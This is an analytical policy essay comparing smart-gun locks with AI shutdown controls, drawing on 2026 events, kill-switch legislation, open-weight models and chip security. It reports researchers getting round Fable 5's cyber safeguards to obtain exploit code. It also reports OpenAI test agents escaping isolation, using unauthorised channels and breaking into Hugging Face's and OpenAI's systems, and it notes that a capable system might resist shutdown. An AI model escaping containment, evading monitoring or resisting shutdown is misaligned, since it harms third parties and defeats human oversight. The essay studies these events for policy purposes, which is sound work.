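Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) how it combined several of these controls. It set the classifiers for its Fable 5 model to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The designer of a smart gun's lock has to make the same trade-off between false rejection and false acceptance before selling the gun, while Anthropic can change its setting for every user at any time.

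### What a gunmaker can no longer change

Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 smart guns a year for 20 years when it discovers a fault in the lock and corrects the design. A year later, it has sold 10,000 guns with the corrected lock, fewer than 5% of its total sales, and up to 200,000 owners still have the faulty one. The maker can announce a recall, but owners have to hear about it and send their guns back. Even the Armatix iP1, which ran on software, needed a USB tool for an update.

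Handguns can stay in use for decades, and New Jersey's 2002 law let residents keep the ones they owned. If its ban had taken effect, ordinary handguns would probably have outnumbered smart guns in the state for many years. An AI provider, by contrast, can install a new control on its own servers and apply it to every user's next request. It can also retire an old model so that nobody keeps using it.

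The maker of an ordinary handgun can't disable it after selling it, which gives the owner some security. The gun will keep working even if its maker goes bankrupt or gets into a dispute with the government. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had no such assurance about the company's AI systems.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use for defending computer systems.

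Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The rest happened in one day, 12 June (times are Eastern):

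- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m. the government phoned to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.
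- By about 10 p.m. users everywhere had lost access.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on export-control law, which mostly concerns goods and technology going abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

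The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same exploit code. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Both could be right, since a company can respond too slowly to a problem that turns out to be small.

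### Anthropic could stop its models but could not choose for whom

Anthropic cut off its users less than five hours after receiving the letter. No law had required it to build a shutdown switch, and it needed no new device because it already controlled the servers. It left all its other models running.

However, the government had made a narrower request, to keep foreign nationals out, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The company already blocked foreign adversaries, according to Axios, but a user's location is easier to establish than their citizenship. A network or billing address suggests which country someone is in. A Canadian engineer in Ohio may share both addresses with her American colleague, and if their employer has one account for the whole office, the provider may not know that they are two people.

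To comply without cutting off everyone, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from its users, and it said it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to establish nationality. Such controls would make a future shutdown more precise, but every user would have to provide more personal information in advance.

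Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would not have solved this problem, because it would require companies to be able to suspend an "account, user, or use pattern" but not to find out who their users are. The ability to suspend a use pattern could still have helped. Anthropic might have blocked the kind of request that Amazon had reported, for Americans and foreigners alike, and kept the model available for other requests. It eventually did this, after the models had gone offline.

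### The repair

The government allowed Mythos back first. On 26 June it let organisations on an approved list use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer had to check anyone's nationality, only whether an organisation was on the list. The list was practical for Mythos, which had a few known customers, but it would not have helped most users of Fable, which stayed offline.

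Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. For the first week, many subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

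Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the software company Vercel that the underlying model was the same as before, with more robust classifiers around it. Customers did not have to return or install anything. If a gunmaker had improved its lock in the same 19 days, only the guns it had not yet sold would have had the new lock.

A 99% block rate would be less reassuring on a gun than on a provider's servers. If each attempt to get round the classifier had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A thief can make 100 attempts on a stolen gun at home without the maker knowing. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, which gives it a chance to notice failed attempts and close the account before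 one succeeds.

The update also made the model worse for some people. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Unlike a gun owner, who could keep an older gun, users could not keep the old version. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is blocked usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

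The government kept some control after the repair. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

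In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the tests in an environment meant to be isolated, without the classifiers it uses to prevent such attacks in its public products. AI agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and its staff linked them to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging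 Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Hugging Face could protect its own machines without knowing whose agents were attacking them, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off, because they were running on OpenAI's servers. From 13 to 19 July, the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI had the means to do that weeks earlier. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen related behaviour in late May, but the people leading the company's response to an earlier security problem in July did not know how significant that behaviour was. A law requiring OpenAI to have a switch would have made no difference here, because it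 already had one and the people who could have used it did not realise that they should.

### Would the bill have covered either incident?

Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a covered incident. The table compares the two episodes with the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives draft.

| Part of the definition | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, July |
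|---|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down | No | No sign of one |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | None reported | None reported |
| Concealment by the system from monitoring or shutdown | No | Arguable, since agents used unauthorised channels |
| Loss of control: the system pursues an unintended goal | Unlikely, since it did what the user asked | Yes, unless the testing exclusion applies |
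| Outside structured testing | Doubtful, since Amazon's researchers were probing the safeguards | Disputed |

The June episode does not seem to meet any of the four alternatives. Someone had got round Fable's safeguards, but the model had not removed them itself or pursued a goal of its own. Lieu has cited the Commerce Department's improvised order as a reason to give the government a proper shutdown power, yet his bill would not have authorised that shutdown. Those who think the order was unjustified may count this in the bill's favour. But the bill could also delay the response to a real danger. If a model readily helped people attack power stations, it would be doing what its users asked, and the Secretary might be unable to order a shutdown until the attacks had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage.

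The July episode is a much better example of lost control. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. The bill would not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

The testing exclusion is the harder problem. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* suggests that it may exclude the event, and CyberScoop's commentary presents this as certain. But a court could decide either way, because the draft does not define "other structured testing" and the break-in itself happened on Hugging Face's live systems, which had no part in any test.

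The timing helps explain the poor fit. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The sponsors later cited the incident, but they had not drafted the exclusion with it in mind. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to report every time they succeed. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and end it once a system affects anything outside. The change would matter to other companies too, because Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

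Even a better definition would not have stopped the July attack sooner. The bill would let the Secretary send an order to the company responsible, but nobody knew which company that was until 20 July, and OpenAI had begun shutting down the tests on 19 July. The bill would not require a victim such as Hugging Face to report an attack.

### Where the provider's control runs out

A provider can stop its own model, but an agent often depends on several companies. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces text, from the program that turns the text into actions. He notes that whatever the model produces, someone can stop the program by ordinary means, such as cancelling its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection. But the program, the accounts and the model may each belong to a different company.

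Suppose a retailer has an agent that orders stock. One company provides the model, the retailer runs the program, and a bank makes the payments. If the provider shuts the model down, the agent may switch to another. When Fable came back, Zheng advised Vercel's customers to set up fallback models so that they would still get an answer when the new classifiers blocked a request. If the retailer had set up fallbacks for outages, it might hardly notice the shutdown, and the agent would keep spending money. To stop it, the retailer would have to halt the program or the bank would have to refuse the payments, and orders already placed would still arrive.

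A capable enough system may also act to prevent its own shutdown, so the controls need to be somewhere it cannot reach.

An effective shutdown can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the loss of Fable as deeply jarring for developers and other early users. Axios reports that the withdrawal also weakened the cyber defences of American allies. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Unlike New Jersey's ban, shutting down a hosted model affects existing users first, and a more successful model has more of them.

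Smaller interventions can also fail people when they most need the system. While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to analyse records of the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face was in much the same position as a gun owner whose lock does not recognise her during a burglary, except that it had an alternative, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines.

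Backups like this make it safer to stop a model, and the bill would have the Secretary consider requiring them. But they also make the stop less complete, because work can continue on another model. A hospital that loses its main model should be able to switch to another at once, but a runaway agent should not be able to do the same. An order that only names the model to shut down would treat both cases the same way, so it may also need to specify which work must stop and which may continue on a backup.

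## Can an override be required when users hold the model or the chip?

A law can make a developer build an override into a model that people download, but it can't make those people keep the override. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as a gunmaker after a sale, and in some ways a worse one. AI chips are a more promising place for a control because their owners can't copy them. But the U.S. chip bill closest to becoming law would help the government find chips, not switch them off.

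### Why can't a developer recall an open-weight model?

A developer releases an open-weight model by posting its weights online. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines. Running it doesn't require contacting the developer, so the developer doesn't see users' requests and has no account to suspend.

If the developer later finds a fault, it can take down its own files, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. The copies people already have will keep working, and the developer may not know who has them.

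A developer could add a check that requires approval from the developer's server before each answer, but the check would run on the user's machine, so the user could disable it. Safeguards trained into the model have the same weakness, because anyone who holds the weights can change them.

Gun owners can tamper with locks too, but they have to do it one gun at a time. If one owner in 1,000 has the skill to defeat a lock, then among 10,000 owners with one locked gun each, ten can unlock theirs. If one of a model's 10,000 users removes a control and shares the altered copy, the other 9,999 can use it without any skill. A control on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand its most capable user.

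The person running a downloaded model can always stop it by closing the program. Third parties lack an override, which a cloud company can sometimes supply by cutting off the machines it rents out. The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each takes up half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Many users would have to rent that much equipment. But the cloud company would need to know which customers were running the model, and it could not stop a company that ran the model in its own data centre.

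A developer's best chance to act is before it releases the weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on its own apps in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Before doing so, it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. While the model was available only through Moonshot's own service, the company could also have withdrawn it or changed it for everyone. A longer period of hosting would give a developer more time to find problems. Once the weights are out, the developer can't respond to an incident by weakening the model further, and someone may restore the ability it reduced.

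### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best models in existence could be larger.

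A rule that covers only hosted models can therefore keep a new ability from becoming widely available for a few months at most. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June partly because it feared that foreign military intelligence services might use it. Less than five months later, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's measure of general ability. Moonshot had reduced Kimi's hacking skills, however, so it may not fully replace Fable 5 for the uses that worried the department.

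The AI Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for issuing its shutdown rule, about as long as open models lag behind hosted ones. By the time the rule was issued, open models might roughly match the hosted models that were on sale when the bill passed.

This matters more for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who loses access to a hosted model can wait a few months and download something similar. But shutting down OpenAI's agents would have stopped their attack on Hugging Face no matter what models other people had. Even against misuse, a three-month delay has some value if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws attackers would look for.

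### Does the AI Kill Switch Act cover a company that only releases weights?

An override probably can't be required when users hold the model or the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives draft covers only companies that operate the AI system or something that incorporates it, offer it to others through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

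A company that only gives away weights seems to fail all three. It doesn't run the model for anyone else, and free files bring in no direct revenue. A court might stretch "other similar mechanism" to include a download page, but someone who downloads a model receives the model itself, not access to a service. This reading fits Lieu's statement that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

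Other businesses that use open-weight models are harder to classify. The table assumes that the model's development cost passes the bill's other threshold.

| Company | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|
| Releases weights free and offers no hosted service | Probably not |
| Releases weights and earns $600 million from hosting the same model | Yes for the hosted service; unclear for downloaded copies |
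| Earns $600 million from hosting a model that another company released | Apparently yes |
| Runs a downloaded model only for its own staff | No, because it doesn't offer the model to others |

The third row means that the bill would reach some open-weight models after all, through the companies that host them for customers.

The second row shows a drafting problem. The draft would require the company to be able to "shut down such technology", without limiting this to copies the company controls. Under a literal reading, a company that had released its weights could never comply. The Secretary would probably apply the duty only to the hosted service, but the wording is open to dispute.

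The Secretary could also use the yearly update of the definitions to cover companies that only release weights. Those companies would then have a duty, but they would have no way to reach the copies users hold.

### California's attempt, 2024

California had already run into this problem with SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Early wording included copies of a model and versions derived from it, and open-model developers feared this meant copies on other people's machines. They could not shut those down, so the duty would in effect have banned them from releasing any model large enough to be covered.

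Wiener amended the bill so that the duty applied only to models and derivatives under the developer's control. In August 2024, after the amendment, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that people would hesitate to build on a downloaded program if they thought someone might delete it. The amended bill did not require anyone to delete users' copies, so her argument applies better to the earlier wording. The amendment made compliance possible, but only by exempting downloaded copies.

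SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The requirement would have covered only customers using enough computing power to train one of the largest models, far more than someone would need to run a downloaded model on ten rented chips.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Perez. He mainly criticised it for judging models by their size and cost, so his view of the shutdown clause is hard to infer from the veto.

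A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the incident-reporting law, which does not require a shutdown capability. It does require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. This is relevant to shutdown because a developer could not recall a stolen copy of a hosted model, just as it cannot recall an open-weight model.

### Three controls that could go on a chip

An on-chip control is a function built into an AI chip that can report on, limit or disable the chip's use. Proposals include location checks, licences that expire and remote disabling.

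A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. If the chip were in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 30 milliseconds. As long as the key stays secret, a chip cannot appear nearer than it is. A slow network can make it appear farther away and raise a false alarm, but an alarm need only lead to an enquiry.

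A chip with an expiring licence works for a set period, such as 30 days, and then slows down or stops unless its owner loads a new licence signed by the issuer. The licence is therefore an interlock, like a smart gun's lock. Remote disabling is an override, since the chip keeps working until it receives a genuine order to stop.

| Control | Hardware | Firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Network |
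|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A secret key that is hard to extract | Signs and returns the server's messages | A connection to a server close enough for accurate timing |
| Expiring licence | A clock or counter that the owner can't turn back, and a way to limit the chip | Checks the signature and expiry of each licence | Little; the owner can load a licence from a file |
| Remote disabling | A way to stop the chip that the owner can't bypass | Checks that the order is genuine | A connection whenever the order has to arrive |

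An owner can avoid a remote disabling order by keeping the chip off the network, but a licensed chip kept offline still stops when its licence expires. The licence is therefore the stronger control, but it is also more dangerous when something goes wrong. Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licences that expire on different days, and the issuer's system breaks down. More than 3,000 chips will stop every day until someone repairs it, including any that a hospital depends on. If a remote disabling system breaks down, all 100,000 keep working. Designers of smart guns face the same choice when they decide whether a dead battery should leave the gun locked.

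Expiring licences and remote disabling also act on the chip rather than on a particular model, so disabling a chip stops everything running on it. To stop one open-weight model everywhere, an authority would have to know which chips were running it, so chips would have to report what their owners were running. An earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have ordered a study of such reporting and of a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

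### The Chip Security Act

The act is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this smuggling as large-scale and says it undermines American export controls. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the act in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that companies export to or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone somewhere illegal.

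Despite its name, the mechanism need not be on the chip. It could be a periodic inspection of the data centre, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a location check like the one described above. Commerce could accept different mechanisms in different regions. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections described only as "periodic" may give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection holds unless Commerce makes the visits unpredictable.

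The June text of the act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The bill's text, however, says only that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require one, which is not a prohibition. The first rules must address detecting diversion, which does not require a kill switch. But the Secretary would then have to study further ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could later require those judged appropriate. If Congress wants to rule out kill switches, a direct ban would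 be clearer.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would probably include it and two other chip measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach the measures. On 4 December the final text was still to come, and Congress had not yet voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good, though its wording may differ from the June version.

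### Does a maker gain by saying that a control can't be built?

Unlike New Jersey's 2002 law, the June version of the Chip Security Act would require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This avoids requiring something that doesn't exist, but it gives chipmakers a reason to understate what they can do.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests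 for comment.

Foster supports the bill, and his account depends on his memory of private talks, but Nvidia's actions soon made it somewhat more credible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neocloud" customers, companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. Unlike the large gunmakers, Nvidia began to introduce its control before any law required it. It may have expected to be required to anyway, and using its own software gives it more say over how the tracking works.

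### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

Nvidia objects much more strongly to a switch than to tracking. The dispute became public in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip.

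Nvidia then argued against such controls under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It said a permanent way to disable a chip would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It said phone tools for finding or wiping a lost device were different because the owner chooses to use them. The success of California's phone locks gives this argument some support. Nvidia also has money at stake, because foreign buyers may prefer chips that Washington can't turn off.

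China's reaction shows that suspicion of a kill switch can reduce sales even if there isn't one. It is harder to say by how much, because the Chinese government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and American export controls were already limiting what Nvidia could sell there. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, calling it a danger to supply chains, an objection that goes well beyond kill switches.

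Supporters of location checks reply that they don't want a switch either. The Center for AI Safety argues that without the checks, American officials must choose between broad restrictions, which drive customers to Chinese chips, and looser ones, which let smugglers divert American chips on a large scale. If officials could verify where chips were, they could approve more exports. The June text partly reflects this argument, since it requires the Secretary to consider recommending looser export rules for chips that have the mechanisms.

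This is a good answer for a buyer who trusts the United States but falls under a broad export restriction. It is less useful to a buyer who distrusts the US government, because a maker that can update a chip's firmware could perhaps add a disabling function later, and the buyer would find it hard to check what an update does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that the required mechanisms could create new weaknesses for attackers to use. A flaw in a location check might reveal where a company keeps its equipment, though that would be less serious than a flaw in a kill switch, which could let an attacker turn off thousands of chips at once.

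### What happens to old stock?

| | Smart gun | Open-weight model | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Its owner | Anyone who has downloaded it | Mostly data-centre owners |
| Who can update it? | Usually only the maker, if the owner sends it back | Whoever holds a copy; the developer can only offer a new version | The maker writes new firmware, but the owner may have to install it |
| Who can remove the control? | A skilled owner or thief, one gun at a time | Anyone with the skill, who can then share the altered copy | The owner, if it is only software; very few people, if it is part of the hardware |
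| How much old stock remains? | Most of it, for decades | Potentially every copy, since files don't wear out | Chips sold before the rule, a shrinking share if sales keep growing |

The Chip Security Act would not require owners to add a mechanism to chips they already have, though a chip already abroad could come under the rules if someone transferred it. Old chips would still lose importance much faster than old guns. Suppose a maker sold 1 million chips last year and its sales double every year. Over the next three years it will sell 14 million chips with the new control. All its earlier sales total about 2 million, so only one chip in eight will lack the control. The gunmaker in the earlier example had steady sales, so 87% of its guns would still have the old lock after three years.

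A small share of old chips could still defeat a shutdown order. If ten chips can hold a model the size of Kimi K3, the 2 million chips without a shutdown control could run up to 200,000 copies.

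## Who should be able to stop an AI system, and what does a mistake cost?

The person who first sees an AI system doing harm often can't stop it, and those who can may not know about the harm. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers who want a kill switch have left it unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and what would justify using it. The answers depend partly on how much harm a mistake would do, since stopping a safe system can also hurt people.

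### Six candidates

Perez treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest way to stop a machine. Anyone can see that a rider is in trouble and may press the button. Even this can fail. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

Bystanders may not notice when an AI agent goes wrong. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems also run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Several companies may control these places, and each knows different things.

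| Who | What they are likely to know | What they can stop | How they might misuse or neglect the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the system did to them | Their own use | Ignore a danger to other people |
| Deploying firm | How the system performs in its own business | Its own program and the tools the agent can reach | Keep a profitable system running |
| Developer | Test results, and patterns across many customers | A hosted model, for everyone | Protect its revenue, or cut off a rival |
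| Infrastructure provider | How much computing a customer uses, but little about why | Servers and accounts | Drop a customer to avoid trouble |
| Regulator | Reports from many companies, and secret intelligence | Whatever it can order companies to stop | Punish opponents, or censor |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, after a delay | Whatever the parties before it control | Act too late, or let one company use a lawsuit to obstruct another |

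Developers know the most about what a model can do, but they also profit from keeping it running. The firms that deploy it may notice harm sooner. Perez compares these firms with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but employ engineers who can inspect them. A hospital that rents a hosted model can't inspect it in the same way and has to rely on what the developer says about it.

Developers are already deciding when to stop their own systems. In September 2026, OpenAI described a process in which staff have 30 minutes to verify an automated alert, and said it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The commentator Goryachev (2026) objects to a private company setting the conditions for shutting down a system it built. But someone has to set the conditions for the first half hour, and a regulator or court is unlikely to act that quickly.

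### Why people distrust a switch that someone else holds

Owners can test a smart gun's lock before relying on it, and can sell the gun if the lock works badly. The lock fails by accident, but a company or government with a remote switch could disable the gun on purpose when its owner most needs it.

A wrongful remote order could also affect far more people than false rejections by individual guns. If 100,000 people each try to fire a smart gun with a 1% false rejection rate, about 1,000 will have to try again, whereas one wrongful remote order could disable all 100,000 guns.

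NRA-ILA objects to mandates that use smart guns as "the pathway to making traditional firearms illegal", and to third parties being able to disable a gun. Some gun owners could go further. They keep a gun because they doubt that the police would arrive in time, or because they fear what a future government might do. A switch that the government controls would defeat the gun's purpose for them, even if no official ever used it. They couldn't rely on the present government's promises, because the next government would inherit the switch. Even if misuse were rare, it would be most likely in the kind of crisis for which they bought the gun.

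AI users can make a similar argument about speech. People use AI models to write, translate and look things up, so a government that can switch off a model can interfere with all of these at once. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop generating illegal content they discover, and regulators can suspend the service of a provider that refuses to make corrections. An American official would need a pretext, but could probably find one in the AI Kill Switch Act's loose definition of lost control. The bill's appeal procedure could leave the model off for a week, which is long enough to matter before an election. Officials could also suspend a "use pattern", such as requests for help with hacking, and they could use that power to block questions about a protest.

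The bill would limit shutdown orders to listed incidents and require a proportionate response, so *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) exaggerates when it claims that the government could shut AI down "on a whim". A more realistic fear is that an official would follow the procedure but stretch the definition of a listed incident.

### The case for public authority

An AI system can hurt people who never agreed to use it and have no contract with its developer. In July, Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not switch off the OpenAI agents attacking them. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once. A regulator could also act when the developer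 has a financial reason to wait.

Aviation regulators already have this kind of power. In March 2019, they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a second one crashed, before anyone had established the cause. Perez notes that China's regulator acted on 11 March and Europe's on 12 March, while the American regulator waited until 13 March. A government may be slower to act against one of its own country's manufacturers, so having several regulators provides some safety.

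The U.S. government can already stop some AI systems, as the June 2026 suspension showed. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent legal framework for using it. If Congress rejects a shutdown law, officials will keep that power, and users will get no new protection against its misuse. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes him calling for "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. Even people who distrust the government with that authority have good reason to want a clear process for using it.

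### When is a stop worth the risk?

Suppose that someone with the power to stop a system thinks there is a chance *p* that it is dangerous. Stopping a dangerous system prevents harm worth *H*, and stopping a safe one costs *C*. On average, a stop prevents harm worth *pH* and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth making if:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is to stop when:

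*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

If leaving a dangerous system on is as bad as stopping a safe one, stopping a system is justified when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 50%. If leaving a dangerous system on is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

*H* must be the harm that the stop prevents minus any harm it causes. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec responded to a fire on the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, which were helping to hold the train on a slope. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. Switching off an AI agent partway through a task could also be dangerous, for example if it had moved only half of a hospital's patient records.

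### A handgun lock

Each time someone tries to fire a smart gun, its lock either allows or blocks the shot. Suppose a stranger who can fire the gun does $90,000 of harm on average, while wrongly refusing the owner at a shooting range costs perhaps $10 in annoyance. The gun should then stay locked if the chance that the user is a stranger is more than about 1 in 9,000.

If the owner is facing a burglar, a wrongful refusal might cost $810,000 on average. The threshold for refusing becomes $810,000 / $900,000, so the gun should fire unless the lock estimates more than a 90% chance that the user is a stranger.

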